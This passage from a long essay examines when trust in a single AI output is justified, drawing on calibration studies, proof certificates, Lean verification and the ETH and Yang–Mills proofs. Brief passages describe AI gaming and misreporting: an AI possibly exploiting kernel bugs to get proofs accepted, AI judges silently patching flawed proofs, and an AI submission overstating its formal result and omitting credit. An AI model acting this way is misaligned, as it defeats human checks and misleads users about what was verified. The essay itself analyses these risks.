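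Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions shows both the value of agreement and its limits. Her eight set-ups all gave the same label to 908 of the 1,199 questions with complete results. That label matched the human coders' for 717 questions and differed from it for 191. Yorke used GPT-4o, a 2024 model far behind current ones, so her accuracy figures are a poor guide to what AI can do now, but other models can also repeat their errors in this way.

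Agreement between the set-ups was therefore good evidence that an answer would match the coders'. The default set-up matched the coders on 79% of the questions where all the set-ups agreed, but on only about 40% (calculated from Yorke's figures) of those where they disagreed. Yet more than half of its mismatches with the coders were on questions where all the set-ups agreed, so comparing the set-ups would not have revealed them.

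Some of those mismatches may be defensible, since a question can fit more than one topic. In 2006, for example, an MP asked about a women's refuge that was short of money. The coders filed the question under law and crime, but three of the set-ups chose social welfare.

Filtering by agreement can also make the accuracy figure misleading. Keeping only the unanimous questions raised the default set-up's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels. It also removed half of the questions about public lands, a topic that the set-ups nearly always labelled differently from the coders. A public body that reported only the 79.0% would be reporting accuracy on an easier set of questions.

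Repeating a question changed its label much less often than changing the prompt did. When Yorke ran the default set-up five times, 5.4% of questions changed label at least once, compared with 24.3% across the eight set-ups. Yorke ran the repeats about five months after the main experiment, so the comparison is approximate. Even so, a user who repeats one prompt may see only a small part of the uncertainty.

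Repetition also cannot expose errors that a model makes every time. Suppose a model gets 20 questions in 100 wrong, and on 10 of them it gives the same wrong answer every time. If repetition exposes the other 10 errors and those answers are discarded, about 11% of the remaining 90 are still wrong, and more repetitions cannot reduce that figure. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that voting can even lower accuracy on hard questions. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being right and all the wrong attempts give the same answer, a majority vote over 15 attempts is right only about 21% of the time.

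Models repeat the same wrong answer often enough to matter. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes work by Tan and colleagues, who collected 15 answers to each question and studied cases in which all 15 were wrong in the same way. A detector that looks for differences in meaning between answers did slightly worse than chance on these cases, although it worked well on errors that varied. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* adds that letting a model reason before it answers makes its errors more consistent, which is a particular worry now that most leading models work this way.

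*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, was confidently wrong on 28% of a set of hard science questions for every experimenter who ran them. Part of the agreement came from the position of the options. When a small follow-up test reordered the options, the model's majority answer kept the same content for only 56% of questions. Vardi and Sedoc's second tier would catch such errors, which repetition alone would miss.

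Asking models from different companies should help more, since the models are trained differently. But their errors still overlap. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six companies' leading models 41 invented financial questions to answer from a folder that also contained irrelevant documents. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, 47% were answered wrongly by most of the models. That figure depends heavily on how the answers were marked, and fell to 14% under a provisional regrading. The models' results were positively correlated under both gradings.

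### What confidence scores measure

A model's stated confidence is the number it writes when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. Its token probability is the probability it assigned to the answer's tokens, which are words or pieces of words, given the text before them. This measures how likely the wording is, which can differ from how likely the claim is to be true. If a model splits nearly all its probability equally between "1000 mg" and "1 g", each gets about 50%, even though both state the same dose.

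Token probability also depends on the preceding text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the probability of the same answers from five small open models after different prompts. The average was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Changing the prompt also changed which answers ranked highest. In 8 of 20 comparisons, it reversed whether stated confidence or token probability was better calibrated.

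In her study, Yorke imagined a public body that sends an output for human review whenever its token probability is below 0.99. With the default set-up, this rule flagged 36% of outputs. The unflagged outputs matched the human coders 83.6% of the time, compared with about 45% for the flagged ones, so the rule picked out many of the doubtful cases. When the set-up asked for step-by-step reasoning, the same rule flagged only 0.9% of outputs and left accuracy almost unchanged. The highest share of outputs flagged for any set-up was 41%.

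The failure with step-by-step reasoning may come from how Yorke's software read the score. When the model reasoned first, the software could read the probability of a topic code mentioned before the final answer. The result shows that a rule for sending "uncertain" outputs to a human can do almost nothing without anyone noticing, but it doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident.

Yorke then analysed 37 policy documents on AI in public services, 19 from UK bodies and 18 from EU institutions. Both expect organisations to test AI outputs and provide human oversight, but let them make many of the choices about measures and pass marks. Some UK guidance recommends running the same prompt several times, but the passages she examined do not specifically address how filtering by agreement raises reported accuracy. She suggests that organisations keep a short record of such exclusions,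 shared errors and review rules, though she has not tested whether this would help.

Many users of commercial models cannot obtain token probabilities. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that Anthropic has never provided them for Claude and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hsiao also found that stated confidence has become a better signal than token probabilities when recent GPT models judge the quality of a text. But stated confidence is not a fixed measure of how much a model knows, because it changes with the wording of the request. When prompts warned Claude Sonnet 4.5 about past overconfidence and asked it to reason before giving a verdict, its calibration error fell from 8.9% to 3.8%.

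### How well calibrated are recent models?

A model can be well calibrated without showing which answers to rely on. If it is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones by that figure. The user also needs the model to state higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong.

The Brier score rewards both qualities. For each answer, it takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average over all answers, and lower is better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to test 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that only a person who had been at a particular place could answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103.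 One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among four options and always states 25%. A perfectly calibrated model can also do worse than this, since one that is right half the time and always states 50% scores 0.25. But no perfectly calibrated model can expect a score above 0.25, so the 0.367 scored by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then one of Google's newest models, is clear evidence of poor calibration. Newer models are not always more cautious either. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions from memory less often than Mythos 5, and gave both more right and more wrong answers.

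Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that answers with higher stated confidence were generally more accurate. However, all eight models they tested on questions with images were overconfident on average. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 10 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated, and almost 60 for the worst.

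Calibration also varies with the task. Sánchez's models answered the financial questions both with only the relevant documents and with the full folder. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open geometry problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. The table compares stated confidence with results. For the financial test, it counts only answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more.

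| Model and task | Average stated confidence | Correct or solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant financial documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full folder | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, relevant financial documents only | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, full folder | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, open problems in geometry | 61.7% | 10.3% |

The geometry result probably exaggerates the model's general overconfidence, because choosing problems with high estimates tends to select those whose estimates are too high. Still, anyone who picks tasks for an AI by asking it what it can do makes the same kind of selection.

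GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence scores did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When given only the relevant documents, it stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, including the 21 that were wrong. Fable 5's scores were more informative. Its answers in the 80–89% range were right about 65% of the time, far less often than those at 90% or above. These figures come from repeated runs of only 41 questions, and Sánchez found that the marking sometimes rejected correct answers in an unexpected format.

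### Checking what a confidence score is worth

An organisation can group a model's past answers by stated confidence, check a sample from each group, and use the measured success rate in place of the model's own number. If a hospital found that its dosing assistant was right on 98% of answers with a stated confidence above 95, but on 70% of those between 80 and 95, the pharmacist would have good reason to treat an answer at 97 differently from one at 85. The pharmacist would be using the model's stated confidence to place each answer in a narrower reference class, with the hospital's checks as the justification for relying on it.

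Choi and colleagues show that checking a random sample of answers from each confidence group gives a sound estimate of accuracy, even when the confidence is badly calibrated. They ran simulations with GPT-5.5, whose true accuracy on a large multiple-choice test was 80.5%. Checking 200 answers, sampled from each group in proportion to its size, gave an estimate with a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points. Checking equal numbers from every group raised the typical error to about 4.6 points, because too many of the checks went to small groups.

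Proportional sampling works well for estimating the system's overall accuracy, but less well for the pharmacist with an answer scored at 85. If only 5% of answers fall in that confidence group, 200 checks would include about ten of them. If seven of those ten were right, the group's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. A hospital that wants confidence scores to guide single decisions should therefore check more of the less confident answers than an overall estimate requires, and repeat the checks whenever the model or the prompt changes.

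## When can a single output be proved correct?

Some AI outputs come with all the evidence anyone needs to check them. If a chatbot answers that 8,051 is 83 × 97, a user can multiply the factors and see that this is correct. She doesn't need to know how often the chatbot gets such questions right, or whether it found the factors by a sound method or by luck. A laptop can do the same check almost instantly for a number with hundreds of digits, even when no existing computer could find the factors.

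Outputs that are hard to find but easy to check, such as the factors of a large number, are the strongest counterexample to the claim that confidence in a single output can't be justified. The user can confirm the factors by multiplying them herself, but she could not have found them without the machine. A sceptic therefore can't object that the assistant added nothing, as he could when a pharmacist confirms a dose in the product information, where he can argue that her justification comes entirely from the table.

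### Answers that come with a certificate

A certifying algorithm is a program that supplies a proof certificate with every output. The certificate is evidence that lets a simple independent checker confirm that the output is correct.

Suppose a program has to find the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, which is the largest whole number that divides both. An ordinary program answers 18. A certifying program also supplies the numbers 4 and −5, and a checker then confirms two things:

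1. 18 divides both numbers, since 252 = 14 × 18 and 198 = 11 × 18.
2. 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. Wrong answers cannot pass the check, and 36, for example, fails because it does not divide 198. The answer 9 divides both numbers, but it has no certificate, because adding and subtracting multiples of 252 and 198 always gives a multiple of 18.

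Some certificates depend on a less obvious theorem. A chatbot could support the claim that 7,919 is prime by supplying the number 7 and the factorisation 7,918 = 2 × 37 × 107. The checker confirms that 2, 37 and 107 are prime, then that 7^7918 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7,919 and that 7^3959, 7^214 and 7^74 do not. A theorem that goes back to the mathematician Édouard Lucas guarantees that only a prime passes this test. The user relies on that theorem, but a single proof of it covers all numbers.

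A "yes" can be much easier to prove correct than a "no". In 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science, a program has to decide whether a set of on/off switches can satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition specifies positions for three switches, and at least one of them must match. Fifty switches have about a million billion possible settings. If the program answers "yes", it can supply one setting that works, which a checker can confirm in a single pass through the list. To prove a "no", the program has to record deductions that rule out every setting, and that record can be enormous.

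If software withholds each answer whose certificate fails, every answer it releases is correct. Certificates can therefore also refute the advance-guarantee reading, on which nobody can guarantee every output before it arrives. The theorem that limits conformal prediction does not apply, because the checker examines the answer itself rather than inferring from other cases. However, nobody can guarantee that the software will release an answer to every question.

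### How Lean checks a proof

Few mathematical results have a certificate as short as a pair of factors, but a complete proof can serve as one. Lean is a programming language in which people write proofs that a computer can check. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, traces it to a Microsoft project that Leonardo de Moura began in 2013 for proving code correct. The process has four stages:

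1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's language, with definitions of any terms that Lean's library lacks.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof, often with the help of programs that fill in routine steps.
3. Lean expands the proof into a complete record of every inference.
4. A small program called the kernel compares each inference with a fixed set of rules, and rejects the proof if any inference breaks them.

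If an AI system invents a false lemma, or a program that fills in steps has a bug, the kernel will reject the resulting inference, so the opacity of the system that found the proof doesn't matter. When a neural network's output is itself a proof, mathematicians can examine its reasons as they would examine a colleague's proof, so Duede's objection that nobody can do this doesn't apply.

The kernel rejects any proof with a gap, even a gap that any mathematician would accept. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a short proof about randomised algorithms that requires a formula to be computable in a reasonable time. The formula uses only simple operations on strings of bits, so when Fortnow wrote the proof in 2025, he thought its computability too obvious to mention. Formalising that step in Lean is very complicated. The main argument also has to treat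 short inputs separately, because one inequality fails for them.

People increasingly ask language models to judge proofs written in ordinary language, without a formal checker. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' verdicts with those of human experts on competition-level problems. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. The models' averages ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%. If a judge scored 87.7% on both measures and 80% of the proofs it received were flawed, about 36% of the proofs it accepted would be flawed. Newer models are probably better judges, but the reason to trust their verdicts would still be their track record. A sound kernel never accepts a flawed proof, however many it receives.

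### Trusting the checker

A user who relies on a kernel still relies on a machine, and often on a proof that no person could read. *ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for auditing Lean proofs, cites a joint statement on a 17-million-line Lean proof released by the mathematician Levent Alpöge. Reading that proof at one line per second, without a break, would take more than six months.

Philosophers were arguing about computer proofs long before Lean existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that nobody could read through and check the whole proof, so belief in the theorem rested partly on a computer experiment.

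Tyler Burge disagreed with such conclusions in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He calls a warrant an entitlement if its holder need not be able to state or understand it. He holds that people are entitled to accept an intelligible statement that someone presents as true, unless they have reasons for doubt. He extends this to computers, which he regards as resources made by rational people. On this view, a mathematician's warrant for a theorem can remain independent of sense experience even if she learned of the proof from a computer. She has to see the screen, but seeing it only gives her access to the statement and does not support it.

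Under Burge's principle, the entitlement to accept an intelligible statement gives way to reasons for doubt. Anyone who knows that chatbots fabricate answers has such a reason, and intelligibility doesn't remove it, because an invented dose is as intelligible as a correct one. The principle is more helpful to someone relying on Lean. A mathematician who has never read the kernel's code can be entitled to accept its result, and once the kernel has checked a proof, the fact that an AI wrote it gives her little reason for doubt.

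Kernels can still have bugs. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) predicts that people will find and fix some in Lean, which it describes as having a good track record but being in "uncharted territory". This is a reference class problem, because Lean earned much of its record on proofs by people who were trying to write correct mathematics. An AI system that searches for anything the kernel will accept may find a bug that those people would never have come across.

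Users can reduce this risk by running the proof through a second kernel written by different programmers. They should also check that the proof adds no axioms of its own and does not use "sorry", a keyword that lets an author leave a step unproved. *ProofVMM* cites an independent audit of a Lean codebase with 175,187 modules, in which the auditors replayed the proof through a kernel and separately examined the statement it proved.

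### Self-proving models

Most AI systems give an answer without proof that it is correct. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose training models to supply one. In their opening example, Bob asks a language model an algebra question and it answers 42. He knows that the model scores 90% on algebra tests, which gives him some reason for confidence but no guarantee that this particular answer is correct.

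Amit and colleagues offer something stronger, based on interactive proofs, in which a checker questions the system that gave the answer.

Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and an AI system reports that their colours differ. He hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the system can answer correctly every time, but if they are the same, it can only guess. It then has a 50% chance of passing one round and about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 in a row. After enough correct answers, the man can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference himself.

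Amit and colleagues call the system that answers the prover, and the checker the verifier. The verifier is an ordinary program that people write for one kind of question and prove to be sound. Its soundness condition is

P(the verifier accepts *y*) ≤ *s*, for every question *x*, every wrong answer *y* and every prover.

Here *s* is a small number called the soundness error. "Every prover" includes provers with unlimited computing power that know exactly how the verifier works, so the condition protects the user against deliberate deception as well as honest mistakes.

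Soundness says nothing about how often a model can prove its right answers. Amit and colleagues measure that separately and call it verifiability.

| Guarantee | What it promises | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | The verifier almost never accepts a wrong answer | Every question |
| Completeness | Some ideal prover can always get the right answer accepted | Every question |
| Verifiability | This model gives an answer and gets it accepted | On average over a stated range of questions |

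The model's record therefore affects how often Bob gets a proof, but the limit on false acceptance holds for his particular question. If a model gets 96% of its answers accepted and *s* is one in a million, at least 95.9999% of all its answers are correct.

The soundness error is the chance that the verifier accepts an answer if that answer is wrong. Bob wants to know the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, which can be much higher when the model is poor. Suppose a model answers one question in 1,000 correctly and can always prove its correct answers, and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong ones. About 91% of the accepted answers could then be wrong. Bob can reduce this share by repeating the questioning with fresh random choices. Three independent rounds would cut the 1% to one in a million, and then only about one accepted answer in 1,000 would be wrong. A certificate for a greatest common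 divisor avoids the problem because its soundness error is zero.

Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such models. In transcript learning, a model imitates exchanges that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it generates its own exchanges and learns from the accepted ones, which works only if it can already produce some. In tests on greatest common divisors, the best model learned from transcripts annotated with intermediate steps and proved its answer correct on 96% of inputs. For the other 4%, a user learns only that she has no proof, since the model may have found the right divisor but failed to supply a valid certificate.

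A fast algorithm for this task has existed since Euclid, so nobody needs a neural network for it. The experiment is useful as evidence that a model can learn to prove its answers as well as give them. Amit and colleagues also count systems that write Lean proofs as self-proving models, with Lean as the verifier. On that view, the mathematical results of 2026 are far more impressive examples of models proving their answers.

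The guarantee depends on the verifier following its instructions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that most work on verifying model outputs either uses verification for training or assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes. The paper keeps the structure of an interactive proof but makes a person the verifier, so its bounds have to allow for that person's errors.

An "interactive proof" can also be about a model's average accuracy rather than a single output. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) use the same mathematics to let a developer convince an auditor that a model's average accuracy is what the developer claims. To check the figure to within about one percentage point, an auditor working alone would have to evaluate on the order of 10,000 outputs, compared with on the order of 100 with the developer's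 help. This makes a published average more trustworthy, but it does not prove that any particular answer is correct.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, says that every method of solving 3-SAT with *n* true-or-false variables needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* above zero. It allows for methods faster than trying every setting of the variables, which takes about 2^*n* steps.

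Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also by Fortnow, explains the result. OpenAI's paper gives an algorithm whose exponent is roughly *n* times log log *n* / √(log *n*). That fraction shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic released its own refutation soon after.

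The kernel could confirm that the formal theorem followed from Lean's rules, but someone still had to check that the theorem was about 3-SAT and the hypothesis. Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, did this within a day and found, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound.

Szeider also calculated how large an input must be before the algorithm does better than trying every setting, a figure missing from OpenAI's paper. The fraction shrinks so slowly that, for the version achieving the paper's main bound, the input must have at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. The theorem is true, but it doesn't provide a faster way to solve real 3-SAT problems.

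The algorithm's importance is theoretical, and recognising this also took expert judgement. Researchers had shown that many other problems must be hard if the hypothesis is true. Fortnow points out that those conclusions have lost their support but may still be correct. The algorithm also gives nothing new for famous problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

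Fortnow had not verified the proof when he wrote that it was safe to assume the hypothesis had been refuted. He still had good grounds, including the Lean proof, Anthropic's separate refutation and two simpler follow-up proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) presented a further simplification.

Simpler proofs matter because a valid proof can leave readers with no idea why the result is true. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student checking every step of a difficult manuscript. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. He was surely justified in believing the theorem, but he lacked the understanding that mathematicians need to extend a result or explain it to others.

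### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists left more for experts to judge. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a physicist's blog post, traces this type of theory to a 1954 paper by Yang and Mills. Physicists use such a theory to describe the strong nuclear force, but nobody had proved that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Stating this in Lean requires a formal definition of such a theory, which is much harder to write than a definition of a prime number.

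A committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by David Gross, examined the Lean proof. In an early statement in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported that the committee compared the proof's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal account. In a later statement, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

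The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. Someone who had relied on the kernel alone would have been right to believe the first theorem but would have had too little support for what OpenAI announced.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. No proof checker could have detected this, because whether a theorem follows from its premises doesn't depend on who thought of them first. Mathematicians who want to know what the AI contributed, or whose work to read next, have to compare the construction with the earlier literature.

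### The gap between specification and intention

Both cases depended on whether a formal statement matched what people meant. The two can differ widely even in simple examples. Suppose a hospital wants proof that a dosing program is safe, and specifies that it must never recommend more than the official maximum. A program that always recommends 0 mg meets this specification, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The hospital meant that the program should give the right limit, so it has to require the program to match the official table at every GFR. Even then, the proof would not show that the table is up to date.

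Lean's conventions can also mislead a reader. In its whole-number arithmetic, 3 − 5 is 0 because whole numbers stop at zero, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A theorem containing a minus sign may therefore mean something different from the same line in a textbook. A theorem with contradictory conditions is worse, because it applies to nothing. Lean would accept a proof that every patient whose GFR is both below 30 and above 44 can take 5,000 mg of metformin a day.

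The gap is even wider when people use a Lean proof as evidence that a whole paper is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT-6 a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it found the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. Anyone who took this as confirmation of the original argument would have been misled. Naik and colleagues saw similar behaviour in AI judges, which sometimes supplied a missing justification instead of marking its absence as an error.

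Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in a much more important case, OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem uses *m* + 5, which gives a weaker bound, and proves it by a different calculation. They accept that Lean establishes the main theorem and do not say that the written lemma is false, but they argue that the paper's intermediate steps still need ordinary peer review.

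A reader who only needs to know that the theorem is true can ignore the written proof, provided the formal statement is right. But a mathematician who wants to use the lemma elsewhere needs the lemma itself, and the Lean code does not support the paper's version of it.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result concerns a single method that would have to work for every possible text, so it is not a fatal objection to formal proof. Experts need only decide whether one statement, often much shorter than its proof, means what they think it means. Szeider's check and the Yang–Mills committee's work are evidence that they can, although the committee took weeks and found a fault.

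### Questions with no formal specification

Nobody can write a verifier for a question until they can say precisely what makes an answer correct. Amit and colleagues assume a function that assigns the correct outputs to each input. Such a function is easy to define for greatest common divisors, but no one has one for "Should this patient take metformin?" or "Is this applicant suited to the job?", and people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about the answer.

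*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Training is a plausible explanation. Amit and colleagues note that developers have widely adopted a version of their second method, in which a model learns from answers that a verifier accepts. A verifier that lets users check answers can therefore also give developers almost unlimited feedback. Open-ended tasks have no equivalent, so developers must rely on human judgements, which are slower and less certain.

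If that explanation is right, success in mathematics is weak evidence about an AI's answer to an open-ended question, because the model may be less accurate on such questions and the user no longer has the check that made the mathematical answer safe to accept. A person who trusts a chatbot's career advice because the same model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis is judging the advice by the model's record on the wrong kind of problem.

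Many practical questions have parts that a program can check. In a business plan, a program can confirm that the monthly figures add up and that the loan is repaid by the stated date if sales grow by 5% a year. It cannot prove that sales will grow by 5%, because that depends on customers. The check is still useful because the owner then knows that any remaining doubt concerns the assumptions and not the arithmetic.

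## What is the alternative of securing scrutiny, and can it do without trust?

When nobody can prove an AI's answer correct, the company behind it can still make the answer easier to test. It can show which document the assistant drew on, record the model version and give users a way to report mistakes. A hospital can give its pharmacists time to check a dose and the authority to overrule the software. Supporters of this approach concede that no company can vouch for every answer its chatbot gives, so they aim to secure the conditions for scrutiny, meaning the information, access, skill, time and right to challenge that let someone test an output.

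The best argument for securing scrutiny is that institutions can control the conditions for it. A provider that answers millions of questions a day cannot ensure that each answer is true, but it decides which records to keep and what users can see. A pharmacist can test the answer in front of her, even though she cannot work out from a high average accuracy which answers to doubt. Scrutiny also remains useful when the developer updates the model, because a dose can be checked against the official table whichever model produced it.

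### What people need in order to judge a source

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that society should aim for well-placed trust rather than more trust. In *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, O'Neill and Bardrick (2017) ask whether institutions are trustworthy "in specific, relevant matters", and observe that many untrustworthy institutions have exploited knowing more than the people who trusted them. In a passage in *O'Neill 1*, from REF, a British assessment of the impact of university research, O'Neill says that people need some sense of others' "competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matters" to place trust intelligently. For the pharmacist, the relevant matter is dosing for patients with kidney disease, and the provider's general reputation is only loosely related to it.

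O'Neill is usually credited with four requirements for information that supports such judgements:

- It should be accessible. A reference to a document that the pharmacist cannot open fails this requirement.
- It should be intelligible. A file of the model's billions of numerical settings would mean nothing to her.
- It should be usable. With a patient waiting, she can use one row of a table but not a 60-page report.
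- It should be assessable, so that she can judge whether it is right. "Based on medical guidelines" gives her nothing to judge, but a named document with a date and a section number does.

A company can publish a great deal and still not meet all the conditions for scrutiny. Publication can even make information worse. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen (2022) quotes O'Neill's warning in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that people who expect everything they write to become public may "massage the truth". Employers, for example, may write bland references. An AI developer that has to publish its known faults has a similar incentive to describe them vaguely.

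In *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) define something as transparent to certain people, for a certain purpose, when they can get and understand enough relevant information about it for that purpose. The same assistant can therefore be transparent to an engineer who wants to fix it and opaque to a pharmacist who wants to check a dose. They also distinguish three causes of opacity: secrecy, users' lack of technical knowledge, and complexity that even experts may be unable to understand. Disclosure removes secrecy and training can supply knowledge, but neither reduces a model's complexity.

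The pharmacist does not need to follow the model's workings. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that understanding why an algorithm's decision is correct serves people better than seeing its inner workings. The row for a GFR of 30 to 44 gives her that understanding. Other industries already make products testable without opening them up. Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done*, notes that the chip designer Arm publishes a description of how its multiprocessors are allowed to behave but does not reveal how they work inside, and asks whether AI developers could do the same. That would be much harder for a general chatbot, because many of the questions people ask it have no formal specification.

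### Falsifiability and contestability

Nahema Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research apply similar ideas to AI agents that look for, assess and produce knowledge with little supervision. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (March 2026) proposes that such agents should be competent at their tasks, falsifiable and epistemically virtuous, and that outsiders should be able to verify all three properties. An agent is falsifiable if others can find out when it is wrong, so Marchal and colleagues want agents to state what would overturn their conclusions. Epistemic virtues are good habits of inquiry, such as honesty about uncertainty.

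An agent could have one of these properties without the others. "The limit is 1000 mg because the GFR is between 30 and 44" is falsifiable, since a pharmacist can look up the limit and the GFR. But a careless agent could make equally checkable claims that are usually false. Marchal and colleagues therefore treat openness to testing as an addition to competence. They also align their approach with reliabilism and accept that an AI system can yield justified outputs without understanding them if it reliably tracks the truth.

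Contestability means that people affected by an output can challenge it and have someone reconsider it. Walmsley's *AI and the Value of Transparency* quotes wording from the EU's data protection regulation under which someone subject to an automated decision can obtain human intervention, give their point of view, get an explanation and challenge the decision. Alglave separates contestability from redress, a practical way of getting an error corrected. An applicant who can complain about a rejected passport application, but whose complaint changes nothing, has contestability without redress.

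Contestability gives people the hearing that Smart and colleagues think they are owed. It also helps to find errors, because the affected person often has information that the system lacks. But it is a poor substitute for checking when that person cannot recognise a mistake, since a patient given twice the safe dose of metformin, for example, may not know there is anything to contest.

The table sets out what the pharmacist would need in order to test the answer of 1000 mg.

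| Condition | What she needs | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The source, its date, and the drug and GFR that the assistant assumed | The provider |
| Access | The product information itself, which she can open without going through the assistant | The regulator and her employer |
| Skill | Knowledge that the limit changes at GFRs of 30 and 45, and that a maximum is not a recommended dose | Universities and professional training |
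| Time | A few minutes before the patient leaves | Her employer |
| Right to challenge | Authority to hold the prescription, and a person who will act on her report of an error | Her employer, the provider and the law |

Most of these are outside the provider's control. A company could publish perfect records, and the answer could still go untested because the pharmacy has one member of staff and a queue. *Transparent to whom? No algorithmic accountability without a critical audience* makes the same point about algorithms in organisations. Marchal and colleagues share Hila's worry that people who hand more of their thinking to AI may become less able to act as that audience.

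### Who explains the explanation?

Durán, the main defender of computational reliabilism, argues that transparency cannot justify belief in an output at all. One of his objections is that whatever makes an algorithm transparent needs justifying too. Suppose a program classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or harmless, but nobody can follow how it does so. Developers add a second program, which reports that the size, shape and colour of the mole decided the result. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) ask what reason a doctor has to believe this report. The second program may ignore relevant variables or group cases in a biased way, and its attractive heat maps are no evidence that it doesn't. A third program could explain the second, but someone would then have to justify the third. In the slides for his talk *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic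 science*, Durán concludes that this regress ends in paralysis, because no belief would ever be established.

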